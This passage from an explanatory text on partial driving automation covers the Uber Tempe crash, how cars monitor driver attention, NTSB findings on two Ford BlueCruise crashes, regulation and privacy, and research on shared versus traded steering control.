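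The car's sensors detected Herzberg from about 350 feet away, and when police re-created the scene at the same hour, an officer in the car could see a colleague standing in for her from 637 feet, so darkness does not explain why both the car and its operator failed. Uber's decisions linked the two failures. The company held back its own emergency braking and switched off Volvo's because it assumed an operator would be watching, but it also removed the second operator and rarely checked on the one who remained. Most of the protections, though they may have looked separate, relied on the same person's attention.

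The crash fits Koopman and Osyk's description of the valley, in which a car drives well enough that its supervisor stops paying attention but not well enough to be safe without that attention, though one crash cannot establish the shape of their curve. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times before one killed someone there. In *The Lesson Learned from the Tempe Arizona Autonomous Driving System Testing Fatality*, Koopman calls driver complacency "the expected outcome" of such an arrangement. He puts the American average at roughly one pedestrian death per 500 million miles. No test fleet had driven nearly that far, so he concludes that reasonably safe testing should have caused no deaths. In his view, firing the driver without changing anything else would not prevent the next death.

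Uber settled with Herzberg's family. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, according to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Billeaud and Snow, 2023, *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*).

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed that December, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. It put a second person back in each car, left Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the one-second delay. It also installed a camera that sounds a chime and sends a report to a supervisor when the person in the driving seat looks away from the road for several seconds.

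## How a car checks whether its driver is alert

The camera that Uber installed after the Tempe crash is part of a driver monitoring system, which uses sensors and software to infer whether the driver is attentive and responds with warnings and limits. Many cars on sale have one too, but no supervisor reads the reports. In *DEV*, Halin, Devue and Van Droogenbroeck (2025) propose cars that adapt their automation to the driver's state. They point out that nobody can measure a driver's involvement directly. A car can only estimate it from physical signs, such as a hand on the wheel or the direction of the eyes, and each of these can mislead.

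### Hands, eyes and eyelids

The simplest check uses a torque sensor, which measures twisting force on the steering wheel. A hand on the wheel usually pulls it slightly to one side. If the sensor registers no pull for a set time, the car prompts the driver to hold the wheel. The sensor may miss a hand resting lightly on the wheel, and an occasional nudge will prevent the prompt even if the driver is reading. Before a fatal Tesla crash near Williston, Florida, in 2016, Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip. According to the NTSB, the sensor detected the driver's hands for 25 seconds of that time, or about 1%.

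A touch-sensing wheel has a conductive layer under the rim and detects the change in electrical charge when a hand comes near. It registers even a still hand, so it should produce fewer false alarms than a torque sensor. But neither sensor can show where the driver is looking.

To track where the driver is looking, the car needs a camera, usually on the steering column or dashboard. Infrared lamps light the driver's face without dazzling them, so the camera also works at night and through many sunglasses. Software locates the head and pupils, calculates the direction of gaze and matches it to a zone of the car. In the Ford Mustang Mach-E, the zones include the windscreen, the centre screen, the instrument panel, the front side windows and the footwells. Only looking through the windscreen counts as attentive, so the system treats a long look through a side window as distraction even if the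 driver is checking for a cyclist.

The same kind of camera can look for drowsiness in the eyelids. A common measure is PERCLOS, short for percentage of eyelid closure:

PERCLOS = time with the eyelids at least 80% closed ÷ total time observed

A driver whose eyes are closed for nine seconds in a minute has a PERCLOS of 15%. Ordinary blinks add little because they are short. The measure detects gradual sleepiness better than sudden sleep. A driver whose eyes close once for three seconds scores only 5% for that minute, but at 70 mph the car travels more than 90 metres in those three seconds. A car therefore also needs a rule for a single long closure.

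Some systems instead infer drowsiness from erratic steering, a method that works only while the driver is steering. Ford's version cannot work when BlueCruise is on, and Ford did not design the Mach-E's camera system to detect drowsiness or impairment. The Mach-E therefore has no check for sleepiness on long, monotonous stretches of automated motorway driving, when passive fatigue is most likely.

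Impairment by alcohol or drugs is harder to identify from the face. It can slow eye movements and make the eyelids droop, but so can a bad night's sleep. Some confusion between the two is acceptable if the car only warns a distracted driver, but preventing someone from setting off requires much better evidence.

### From reminder to lock-out

If the software classifies the driver as inattentive, the car has to get the driver's attention without causing a new danger. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) proposed a sequence in *Automated systems need stronger safeguards to keep drivers focused on the road* (2020). It begins with a brief visual reminder. If the driver does not respond, the car adds a sound or a vibration, then uses all three together. Next, it drops further behind the vehicle ahead and pulses the brakes. Finally, it turns on the hazard lights and slows to a stop,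 preferably on the shoulder. The driver cannot use the automated system again on that trip.

Some cars at the time switched the automation off when a driver ignored repeated alerts. IIHS objected that this would leave nobody steering if the driver had passed out.

Stopping and lock-out serve different purposes. A driver who has had a stroke needs the car to stop. Lock-out is meant to deter drivers who could pay attention but choose not to, and it works only if they know about it and value the automation enough to mind losing it.

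In *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024), IIHS said a good system should use two kinds of alert within ten seconds of the driver disengaging, and add a third or begin an emergency slowdown before 20 seconds. The car should start slowing within 35 seconds whatever alerts it has used. At 70 mph, a system that meets this standard can still carry an unresponsive driver more than a kilometre before it starts to slow.

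Ford's first alert depends on where the driver is looking. If the driver looks at the instrument panel for five seconds, a silent message appears there, and a chime follows three seconds later. If the driver looks anywhere else off the road for five seconds, the message and chime come together. This three-second difference in the chime's timing later complicated the crash investigations.

### Three ways of counting glances

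The camera continuously tracks where the driver is looking, and the software needs a rule for judging from this whether the driver is paying attention. The choice of rule can matter more than the quality of the camera.

Under Ford's rule, a timer starts when the driver looks away from the road, and an alert sounds after five seconds. The timer normally resets if the camera detects the driver looking at the road for at least 0.2 seconds. A driver who glances up every four seconds can therefore read a screen indefinitely without setting off the alert.

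A car can also add up the driver's short looks away from the road. Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates new cars for safety, wants cars to detect when these looks total ten seconds within any 30-second period. Only a look at the road of at least two seconds resets the count. Euro NCAP also sets a limit of three seconds for a single look away.

Katja Kircher and Christer Ahlström, of the Swedish National Road and Transport Research Institute, developed an algorithm called AttenD that treats attention as a buffer holding up to two seconds. The buffer loses one second for every second the driver looks away from the road. When the driver looks back, it refills at the same rate after a 0.1-second delay, which allows for the eyes to readjust. When the driver looks at the mirrors or speedometer, the buffer starts to drain only after one second, because checking them is part of driving. The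 algorithm classifies the driver as distracted when the buffer is empty.

Suppose a driver repeatedly looks at a screen for 1.5 seconds and at the road for 0.5 seconds.

| Rule | What happens | First alert |
|---|---|---|
| Resetting timer, 5-second limit | Never passes 1.5 seconds | Never |
| Cumulative count, 10 seconds in 30 | Adds 1.5 seconds in every two | After 13 seconds |
| AttenD buffer, 2 seconds | Falls to 0.5, recovers to 0.9, then empties | After 2.9 seconds |

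AttenD reacts fastest here, but it would also interrupt many harmless actions, such as finding a button on an unfamiliar dashboard. It assumes that attention returns at a steady rate whenever the driver looks back at the road. This is a simplification, because a driver may need longer to understand a busy junction than an empty road. The cumulative count would interrupt fewer harmless actions, but it takes longer to react to a distracted driver, who could crash in the meantime.

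### The San Antonio crash

On the night of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a Honda CR-V that had stopped in the middle lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas. The Honda's driver died. The Ford was travelling at about 75 mph, and neither the car nor its driver braked or steered to avoid the collision. Investigators could not determine why the Honda had stopped, but its driver's blood alcohol was probably nearly four times the level at which Texas presumes intoxication.

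The road was straight and lit, and the Honda would have been in view for about 12 seconds. Another driver had just changed lanes to avoid it. The Ford's driver was following directions on the centre screen to a charging station. He told Ford afterwards that he was "definitely paying attention to the road".

The car's record of his gaze over the last five seconds suggests otherwise. The table below compares the glances the NTSB reported with the three rules. It assumes that the timer and the count started at zero and that the AttenD buffer was full, which favors the driver.

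| Seconds before impact | Looking at | Ford's timer at the end | Total time looking away | AttenD buffer at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Centre screen | 1.4 s | 1.4 s | 0.6 s |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road | Reset | 1.4 s | 0.9 s |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Centre screen | 1.6 s | 3.0 s | Empty |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | Reset | 3.0 s | 0.3 s |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Centre screen | 1.0 s | 4.0 s | Empty |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road | Reset | 4.0 s | 0.1 s |

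The driver looked at the road for one second out of five. Ford's timer never reached a third of its limit, and the software classified him as attentive with medium to high confidence. A shorter timer alone would not have fixed this, because his longest look at the screen lasted 1.6 seconds, within the two seconds that NHTSA's design guidelines allow for a single glance at a built-in device.

Experiments that the NTSB cites help explain why his glances at the road achieved so little. When half the driving clips contained a hazard, younger viewers needed about 0.25 seconds to identify 80% of the hazards correctly, and older viewers needed about 0.45 seconds. When only 1% of clips contained one, people who saw them briefly missed 57% of sudden, obvious hazards. A quiet motorway at night is much more like the second experiment. Ford's 0.2-second reset is shorter than the time even younger viewers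 needed in the first.

Data the car sent to Ford show two earlier alerts for looking away, 29 and eight seconds before the crash. Each came after the driver had looked away from the road for at least five seconds, and possibly eight. The NTSB added these periods to the four seconds in the table and concluded that he had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, more than Euro NCAP's limit of ten.

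The records are too sparse to show whether Euro NCAP's cumulative rule would have triggered an alert. Most of the glance that triggered the first alert took place before the 30 seconds began. Counting only the time the driver looked away within the 30 seconds gives a minimum of about ten seconds, right at Euro NCAP's limit. He may also have looked at the road for two seconds between the alerts, which would have reset the count.

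Its three-second limit for a single look would have produced a warning at least two seconds before Ford's second alert. But Ford's alert came early enough for an attentive driver to stop. The Honda was then about 270 metres ahead, and a driver who took two seconds to react and then braked at 7 m/s² would have needed about 150 metres. The Ford's driver presumably looked up long enough to silence the alert, failed to recognise that the Honda was stationary and went back to the screen.

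An earlier chime might have made no difference if the driver had responded the same way. Requiring a longer look at the road before the system resets addresses the problem more directly, because the alert is meant to get the driver to watch the road. The NTSB concluded that Ford's rule did not effectively reduce distraction, and recommended that Ford's new cars warn drivers when short looks away add up over time.

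### The Philadelphia crash

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., another Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stationary Hyundai Elantra on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. The Elantra's driver had stopped in the left lane to help the driver of a broken-down Toyota Prius, and both men died. The Ford was travelling at 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit. Again, neither the driver nor the car braked or steered.

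The driver had received an alert 26 seconds before the crash. The system recorded her as looking at the windscreen for all of the last five seconds and classified her as attentive with high confidence. The one image the camera saved, two seconds before impact, shows her facing forward with both eyes open. Her left hand is gripping a dark, rectangular object with curved edges, apparently a phone, resting on top of the steering wheel.

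Investigators recreated the scene in another Mach-E. They adjusted the seat and wheel to match the image, had a volunteer hold a phone in the same place, and recorded which zone the system assigned to his gaze.

| Where the volunteer looked | Zone the system recorded |
|---|---|
| Mark on top of the steering wheel, no phone | Instruments |
| Phone held upright on top of the wheel | Windscreen |
| Phone held sideways on top of the wheel | Windscreen |
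| Marks just below the windscreen, no phone | Instruments |

The camera sits on the steering column and points at the driver's face, so it does not capture anything between the top of the wheel and the windscreen. The phone was high enough that looking at it required nearly the same eye position as looking at the road.

The system's gaze measurements could be off by up to 4.1 degrees. At the lower edge of the windscreen, 36 inches from the volunteer's eyes, that is an error of 36 × tan 4.1°, or about 2.6 inches. A more precise camera would reduce mistakes near the edges of zones, but it would not show whether the driver is looking at a phone or the road when both lie in the same direction. For that, the car would have to detect the phone, the driver's hands, or some other sign of reading.

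The test shows that the driver could have used her phone without getting an alert, but it does not prove that she did. Investigators could not examine the phone. The call records show no call or text at the time of the crash, but they would not show the use of most apps. The NTSB considers phone use likely, partly because she was facing forward and still did not respond.

Other explanations are plausible. The NTSB estimated her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice Pennsylvania's legal limit of 0.08, and she had also used cannabis. At her speed, she could have seen the Elantra for about five seconds at most. A car ahead swerved around it just before the crash and may have hidden it for part of that time. Better monitoring might have stopped her from using a phone but still not prevented the crash.

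Looking at the road does not guarantee attention to it. In Volvo's track experiments, drivers looked straight at an obstacle and still hit it. A person can also stare ahead while thinking about something else. So although looking at a screen is good evidence that a driver is inattentive, looking at the road is weaker evidence that the driver is attentive.

The NTSB also repeated an earlier recommendation that all new cars have equipment that can detect alcohol impairment and prevent or limit driving. NHTSA missed Congress's deadline for requiring advanced technology against impaired driving. In 2023, 12,429 people died in American crashes involving an alcohol-impaired driver, so such equipment could save many lives even in cars with no automation.

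### How drivers respond to warnings

Drivers usually respond to an alert, but it is less clear that they then pay attention. The best evidence comes from the month-long Autopilot study by Mueller and colleagues, conducted when the car checked on drivers only through the torque sensor.

IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that 14 drivers received 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. They typically responded within about three seconds, usually by nudging the wheel. Only 72 warnings went beyond the first reminder.

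Between the first week and the fourth, first reminders per 1,000 miles rose 26%, while those that escalated fell 64%. Drivers also took their hands off again sooner after each alert. IIHS president David Harkey said that drivers trained to believe "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds" will do that.

The warnings can be read as a success, because drivers changed their behaviour quickly and an interruption every few minutes may prevent the very long lapses that are most dangerous. But drivers also spent more time looking away and doing other things around the alerts. IIHS notes that if short lapses become frequent enough, the moments of apparent engagement between them have little value. The study had no group that drove without warnings, so it cannot show whether drivers would have been less attentive without them. It also cannot show how people adapt to a camera,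 which makes it harder to stop an alert by tapping the wheel.

The AAA Foundation's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior* (2023) combined an experiment, a survey and observation of everyday driving. AutoVision News' *AAA Research Shows Drivers Become Comfortable With ADAS Over Time* reports that attention warnings became more frequent over six to eight weeks of use. But participants were less likely to use the automation in heavy traffic or bad weather, so they were still careful in some situations.

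In the Volvo trial by Reagan and colleagues, one of the software updates improved the attention reminders. The group with this update still spent more than 30% of its Pilot Assist time on other tasks. But the researchers had recruited only frequent motorway drivers for that group, so the trial cannot show whether the new reminders helped.

Drivers learn to give whatever response the car accepts. They will learn to nudge the wheel if that is enough, and some will learn to glance at the road for only 0.2 seconds if the car accepts it. Designers should choose a response that is hard to give without looking at the traffic, such as keeping the eyes on the road for two seconds, though the camera can misread even that, as it did in the Philadelphia case.

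Some owners try to trick the sensors. Using several kinds of sensor makes this harder, and IIHS recommends combining a camera with measures of steering and of how quickly the driver responds to reminders. IIHS also tests how well systems resist being tricked.

### Rules and ratings

European law now requires distraction monitoring whether or not a car has Level 2 automation, while American law does not require it even for cars that drive hands-free.

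| Source of the requirement | Who has to meet it | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | All new cars since July 2026 | Gaze monitoring and a warning when the driver is distracted |
| UN Regulation 171 | Level 2 systems seeking approval in countries that apply it | Monitoring of the driver's engagement, escalating warnings and a controlled stop if the driver does not respond |
| Euro NCAP | Carmakers that want a top safety rating | Alert after three seconds looking away; detection of repeated short glances and phone use |
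| IIHS | Carmakers that want a good safeguard rating | Two kinds of alert within 10 seconds, a third or a slowdown before 20, and a slowdown by 35 |
| US federal government | Nobody | No performance standard for driver monitoring |

The EU applied its rule to new models in 2024 and to every new car in 2026. Its technical requirements say the car must warn a driver who looks down for more than 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, or for more than six seconds at lower speeds. The rule covers both manual driving and partial automation. That makes sense because a distracted driver is dangerous in any car, but it means the EU did not tailor the limits to drivers who only supervise the car.

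UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, deals specifically with Level 2 systems. Carmakers do not have to offer one, but if they do, the authorities assess its driver monitoring as part of the approval. In the United States, manufacturers instead certify that their own cars meet federal standards, and where no standard exists, they can design the monitoring as they like.

In March 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) published its first ratings of the safeguards in partly automated driving systems. It rated one of the 14 systems acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. The best, Lexus's Teammate, began audible and visual alerts four seconds after the test driver looked away while holding a foam block the size of a phone, and started an emergency slowdown after 16 seconds. Seven systems did not combine two kinds of alert within the first 15 seconds. Mercedes-Benz's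 system had no camera for monitoring the driver. Only General Motors' Super Cruise took all three emergency steps of slowing the car, calling for help and locking the driver out of the system.

The Mach-E earned a poor rating, although both of its systems met all the alert timing requirements and reacted immediately when testers covered the camera or the driver's face. Neither system detected that the driver's hands were busy with the foam block. IIHS published these results nine days after the Philadelphia crash, in which the driver was probably holding a phone. A car could also meet IIHS's timing requirements and still miss the pattern of short glances in San Antonio, because timing starts when the software classifies the driver as disengaged.

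The poor overall rating also reflects other factors, such as whether the automation works with automatic emergency braking switched off. The NTSB considers Ford's combination of a camera and a torque sensor better than a torque sensor alone, and notes that BlueCruise compared well with other makers' systems. Both crashes therefore involved one of the better monitoring systems then on American roads.

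In 2020 the NTSB asked NHTSA and SAE International to develop performance standards for monitoring Level 2 drivers, and NHTSA to require them. In 2025 NHTSA told investigators that SAE had shown little interest, but that NHTSA had enough expertise to write the standards alone. It presented the first results of its research that November. In March 2026 the NTSB replaced its earlier requests with a more specific one, that NHTSA require every new Level 2 car to warn about accumulated short glances away from the road, distinguish looking at the road from looking at an object in front of it, and time its alerts to minimize how long the driver looks away.

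The NTSB can only recommend rules, and NHTSA had issued no such rule when the report came out. A standard would take years to reach most cars on the road, which is a reason to start soon. It could also keep carmakers using today's technology if it required particular sensors instead of specifying what they must detect.

Most of these rules use the same time limits on an empty road as in heavy traffic. BlueCruise did too. In the Philadelphia roadworks, with narrower lanes and a lower limit, it allowed the same speed and the same five seconds as before. Halin and colleagues suggest adjusting the automation to what the driver and the car can each contribute. They score each from 0 to 1, call the missing part a deficit, and combine the two:

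cumulative deficit = driver's deficit + car's deficit − 1

If a tired driver has a deficit of 0.7 and the car has one of 0.4, the result is +0.1, so together they cannot cover the whole task and the car should act, for example by stopping safely. If the driver is more alert and has a deficit of 0.3, the result is −0.3 and they have some capacity to spare.

The formula assumes that driver and car cooperate perfectly and that their abilities add up, so it would overstate safety when both tend to miss stopped vehicles in the dark. Nobody has a reliable way to calculate the scores yet, either. The underlying idea is still sound, because five seconds of inattention is much riskier in roadworks than on an open road. A car could already apply it by alerting an inattentive driver sooner wherever its map or camera shows roadworks.

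### False alarms

About half of the 3,858 Autopilot warnings came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel. The sensor had failed to register the hand, presumably because it was still. Some of these warnings may still have been justified, since the driver could have been looking at a phone, but they were wrong about the hands. A driver who hears several of them on every trip can reasonably treat them as a nuisance.

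A camera should do better, but even an accurate one can produce mostly false alarms if drivers are usually attentive. Suppose a hypothetical system checks a driver 1,000 times, and the driver is inattentive during 20 of those checks. If the system detects 90% of the lapses and wrongly flags 5% of the attentive moments, it gives 18 correct alerts and 49 false ones, so almost three-quarters of its alerts are false.

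Designers can reduce false alarms by waiting longer before an alert or by accepting a very short glance as proof of attention, but both make the car more likely to miss a distracted driver. Ford's resetting timer probably spares drivers many unnecessary chimes, but it also failed to respond to the glances in San Antonio. A gentler first alert is a better compromise, because a small visual reminder barely disturbs an attentive driver. The car can then use chimes and braking only when it has stronger evidence that the driver is distracted.

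False alarms matter more when the car's response is more drastic. A driver can easily ignore an unnecessary icon, but a car that brakes to a standstill on a motorway because its camera cannot detect the driver's eyes behind unusual glasses could cause a crash.

### Privacy

A camera pointed at the driver's face can show whether they are paying attention, but also who they are and whether they look tired or upset. How intrusive the camera is depends mostly on what data the car keeps and who receives that data. Software in the car can calculate where the driver is looking and discard the video immediately.

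Ford's system keeps relatively little in the car. It saves six seconds of gaze data and one image of the driver, only when an event such as an airbag deployment, sudden braking by the driver or automatic emergency braking triggers the recording. Ford also collects data remotely. One programme covers a random selection of cars and transmits the time, speed, odometer reading and whether the driver's eyes are on the road each time the monitoring status changes. Drivers must agree to share data before they first use BlueCruise, but can opt out later and keep using it. Ford removes identifying details for its own analysis, but can still link records to a particular car for an investigation.

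Asking for consent at the start protects drivers poorly if refusing means losing a feature they have paid for, and many will never discover that they can opt out later. Insurers, employers and the police could find a record of a driver's glances useful. The EU's vehicle safety law therefore requires that distraction and drowsiness systems work as a closed loop, keep no more data than they need and give third parties no access to it.

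Deleting all the data would also deprive crash investigators of evidence. Without the stored glances, investigators in San Antonio would have had only the driver's statement that he was paying attention. Even so, they needed Ford's help and a special tool from the camera system's supplier to read the data. The NTSB wants all new Level 2 cars to record driver alerts, which would reveal much less about a person than video. Gaze data from the last 30 seconds before the crash, stored only in the car, would have shown whether the San Antonio driver exceeded Euro NCAP's limit.

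## Steering together instead of taking turns

Volvo's researchers concluded from their track experiments that a car should either drive without needing its driver or share control with the driver all the time. Sharing usually means haptic (touch-based) shared control, in which the driver feels the car's force through the steering wheel. A driver who is steering has to look at the road, whether or not a camera is monitoring them.

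### Two forces on one wheel

A motor on the steering column adds its own twisting force, or torque, to the driver's. Leaving out the forces that reach the wheel from the road, the total is:

*T* = *D* + *A*

*D* is the driver's torque and *A* is the automation's. Wang, Suga and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive driver-automation shared steering control via forearm surface electromyography measurement*, calculated the automation's part like this:

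*A* = *K*(*a*₁*e* + *a*₂*θ*)

Here *e* is the car's distance from its intended path, measured 0.3 seconds ahead, and *θ* is the angle between the car's heading and the path 0.7 seconds ahead. The weights *a*₁ and *a*₂ are fixed. The further the car strays, the harder the motor turns the wheel back. *K* is the authority setting. When it is zero, the driver steers alone, and raising it makes the motor push harder for the same error.

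Suppose the car is half a metre to the right of its intended path, and the motor pulls left with a torque of 1 newton metre. A driver who wants to stay there, perhaps to give a lorry more room, has to push back with 1 newton metre. If *K* doubles, the driver has to push back with 2 newton metres.

To the driver, the motor feels like a spring that pulls the wheel towards a particular angle. Drivers can also stiffen their side by tensing their arms, as *Impedance Modulation for Negotiating Control Authority in a Haptic Shared Control Paradigm* (2020) explains. If the arms and the motor are equally stiff, the wheel settles halfway between the driver's intended angle and the motor's. If the motor is three times as stiff as the arms, the wheel settles three-quarters of the way from the driver's angle to the motor's.

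In *Haptic shared control*, Abbink, Mulder and Boer (2011) explain that a stiff spring keeps the car close to the intended path but is hard to overpower when the automation is wrong, while a weak one is easy to overpower but gives little help. They found that most designers had chosen the stiffness by trial and error.

Wang and colleagues tested several settings on ten young men, who changed lanes and then moved back in a simulator at 50 km/h. Even the strongest setting was half as firm as that used for a fully automated lane change, and the drivers could always override it.

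| Authority (*K*) | Driver's torque (root mean square) | Distance from lane centre after the first lane change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 N·m | 0.44 m |
| 0.5 | 0.79 N·m | 0.40 m |
| 1.0 | 0.60 N·m | 0.34 m |

Drivers clearly worked less hard as the motor's authority rose. Their position in the lane improved, but not by a statistically significant amount, and the strongest setting led to larger turns of the wheel. Drivers were closest to the lane centre (0.28 metres) when the motor eased off as they gripped the wheel more tightly, which let them take charge without a struggle.

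Authority can also vary with the danger. IEEE SMC's *Honest Evaluations of Shared Human-Machine Control Systems* (2016) describes a design from Delft University of Technology that stiffened the wheel as the car moved away from the lane centre. This increased conflict between driver and motor, because people are usually content to be roughly in the middle. Zwaan, Petermeijer and Abbink (2019), in *Haptic shared steering control with an adaptive level of authority*, instead raised authority when the car was about to cross a lane line. A car 0.6 metres from the line and drifting towards it at 0.2 metres a second, for example, will cross in three seconds. In a simulator test with 14 drivers, their design gave safety margins similar to those of a permanently stiff wheel, with less conflict. In 2020, IIHS recommended a similar approach for production cars, with little feedback near the lane centre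 and firmer support towards the edge.

### Does sharing avoid the problems of supervision?

De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, wrote up a debate they had held in front of students for ten years. The paper starts from six pitfalls of traded control: drivers may lose awareness, lose skills, have an uneven workload, misplace their trust, take more risks because they feel protected, or switch the automation off where it would help.

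Abbink blames these pitfalls on the decision to trade control, not on automation itself. A driver who constantly feels the motor's force learns what the automation is doing and where it struggles, much as a rider gets to know a horse. He cites a simulator experiment in which the automation failed silently just before a bend. Drivers who had been sharing the steering stayed in their lane, while all those who had been supervising the automation left the road.

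De Winter replies that a complete failure at the worst possible moment is rare, and that shared control does little for ordinary driving. In one simulator study, drivers averaged 7.4 centimetres from the lane centre with guidance and 8.7 without it. They also drove faster with guidance, at 113 km/h instead of 106, which may have offset some of the safety benefit. When driver and motor agree, the force can be too faint to feel, leaving the driver unsure whether the system is on. And because no software can always predict what a driver intends, the driver and the motor will push against each other if the driver wants to change lane while the software is set to stay in it.

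His broader objection is that people cause most crashes, so keeping them in the loop preserves their mistakes. This is a good argument for automation that can do without a person, but a much weaker one for a Level 2 car, where drivers still make mistakes by failing to supervise. Abbink accepts that trading control is best once manufacturers take responsibility for what the car does. The two disagree mainly about how soon that will be possible and what drivers should do until then.

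Petermeijer suggests that the choice between sharing and trading control depends on the surroundings. Trading works well when the road is simple and the car can give a long warning. Sharing is better when the automation's limits are unclear and problems arise quickly, because the driver can correct errors as they happen. He expected dense city traffic to be too complex for either. Driverless taxis have since shown that automation can handle some of it, although their passengers do not supervise the driving.

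He also took part in a test-track comparison in which the same software steered a car too close to a parked vehicle. With traded control, drivers took over, which switched the automation off, whereas with shared control they corrected the car's course while feeling the wheel push back. They preferred shared control, but Petermeijer warns that either experience could annoy people into turning the system off. He adds that there is little evidence that sharing control keeps drivers attentive. In Volvo's experiments, holding the wheel did not prevent crashes, although those drivers were only resting their hands on a wheel that steered itself, which demands less than steering.

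### The Delft experiment

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* is one of the few studies to compare sharing and trading directly. Its 24 participants, aged 23 to 36, came from the student and research community at Delft. Wearing a virtual reality headset, they drove on a two-lane country road at a fixed 50 km/h. Other traffic drove at 40 km/h, so they repeatedly had to overtake despite oncoming cars. Each drive lasted less than two minutes. Each participant completed one manual drive, then eight automated ones, four with each type of control, in random order. In every automated drive, the software silently steered towards a motorcycle, and only the driver could prevent a collision.

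With shared control, the motor and the driver could both turn the wheel at all times. With traded control, the motor stopped steering when the driver applied more than 0.2 newton metres of torque, and gradually resumed after the driver had applied less than that for a second.

Drivers reacted sooner when sharing control, by 1.33 standard deviations, and their strongest push on the wheel was gentler. But some of the gap in reaction time may come from the measurement. In shared control, the researchers counted the reaction as the moment when driver and motor began to push against each other, while in traded control they used the moment when the driver's force disengaged the automation. The minimum time to collision with the motorcycle is a fairer comparison, and it was also longer with sharing, though only by 0.35 standard deviations. The two modes did not differ detectably in the amount of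 conflict at the wheel or the smoothness of the car's path.

After each drive, participants rated statements such as "I felt that I had sufficient control" from 1 to 10. The researchers wanted to know whether signals from the car could be used to tell if drivers felt in meaningful control, or able to answer for what the car does. They predicted 15 links between driving data and ratings, and confirmed one. The more driver and motor pushed against each other, the less people felt that the car understood their intentions (slope −0.34, *p* = 0.001). This result remains significant after a strict correction for the number of tests, which is needed because one false positive in 15 tests at the usual 5% threshold would be unsurprising.

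The car was only following a path that the researchers had recorded in advance, so a motor that yields easily can apparently make drivers feel understood even when the software has no model of what they want. Contrary to the prediction, people who reacted later felt more in control. The researchers suggest that a late correction has to be larger and may therefore feel more decisive. If so, drivers' sense of control is a poor guide to how safely they are controlling the car.

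Participants rated shared control higher than traded control on feeling in control, cooperation, safety and trust, but the researchers treated these comparisons as exploratory. Participants felt about equally responsible in both modes. One driver commented that they felt less responsible when the shared wheel forced certain moves, and another said they felt less responsible when traded control left their hands with nothing to do.

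The researchers describe their results as preliminary evidence for a way of evaluating control, not as general findings about drivers. The participants were few and similar, nobody was in danger, and they had no pedals to operate. Both modes were deliberately simple, and the traded version gave no takeover requests. The drives were too short to show how people adapt over days. Because the automation always made the mistake, the experiment did not test cases where the car is right and the driver is wrong.

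### Automation that waits until a crash is near

A car can also leave all the driving to the person and step in only when a crash is imminent, as automatic emergency braking already does. Abbink points out that nobody holds down the accelerator and trusts the emergency brakes, so this kind of automation causes much less complacency. The driver does not have to supervise the system, which monitors the road without the lapses in attention that boredom causes in people. Such systems can use the same sensors and software as a self-driving car.

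Steering can prevent some crashes that braking cannot, because stopping distance grows with the square of speed, while the distance covered during a swerve grows only in proportion to speed. But a sudden swerve by the car is likely to startle the driver, who may steer against it. *The Effects of Driver Coupling and Automation Impedance on Emergency Steering Interventions* (Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues, 2020), which Toyota's research institute helped fund, tested how much authority the car should have at that moment.

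Forty-eight people steered a simulated car at 60 km/h. When a pedestrian, deer or vehicle entered the lane about a second ahead, the automation swerved around it. One group could easily overpower the steering motor, and another had a motor about three times as stiff. For the third group, the car ignored the driver's steering during the swerve. The researchers had told everyone that the automation would always help. On the last drive, the automation either did nothing or swerved into oncoming traffic for no reason.

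| What the automation did | Collisions, low authority | Collisions, high authority | Collisions, driver's steering ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swerved correctly | 29 of 128 | 6 of 128 | 0 of 128 |
| Did nothing | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Swerved into oncoming traffic | 3 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

When the automation worked, drivers mostly interfered with it. When it swerved wrongly, only drivers with the weak motor could usually recover. Drivers with the stiff motor said they recognised the mistake but could not override it in time. The differences in the middle row could be due to chance.

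De Winter uses these results to argue for giving the car full control. He calculates that if the automation acts correctly in 99% of emergencies and swerves wrongly in 1%, there would be 10 collisions per 1,000 emergencies when the car ignores the driver, 55 with high shared authority and 228 with low shared authority. Even at 75% reliability, ignoring the driver would result in slightly fewer collisions.

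The calculation assumes that wrongful swerves happen in emergencies, but in the experiment they happened on a clear road. Ordinary driving gives a car far more chances to make this error than emergencies do, so safety depends on the number of false swerves per real emergency as well as on how the car performs in emergencies. On the experiment's figures, low authority becomes the safest choice once there are more than about 36 false swerves per 100 emergencies. If a driver met such an emergency once in 100,000 miles, a car that ignored the driver's steering would have to swerve wrongly less than about once in 275,000 miles to be the better option. This threshold is rough, since only eight people in each group experienced a false swerve.

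Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest giving the automation high authority when its confidence is high and low authority otherwise. That would help with doubtful detections, but not with false ones that the software scores as certain. Emergency braking is an easier case because braking is usually the right response to an imminent crash. Neither kind of system makes a long drive less tiring, which is much of the reason people buy Level 2.

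### Cars that carry on when the driver steers

Level 2 cars differ in how they respond when the driver steers slightly within the lane. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) compares four makers' systems. Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist accepted the driver's input and kept steering, which IIHS calls cooperative steering. Tesla's Autopilot stopped centering the car until the driver reactivated it. General Motors' Super Cruise also stopped, and resumed only after the driver returned to the middle of the lane and stopped steering, sometimes with a delay.

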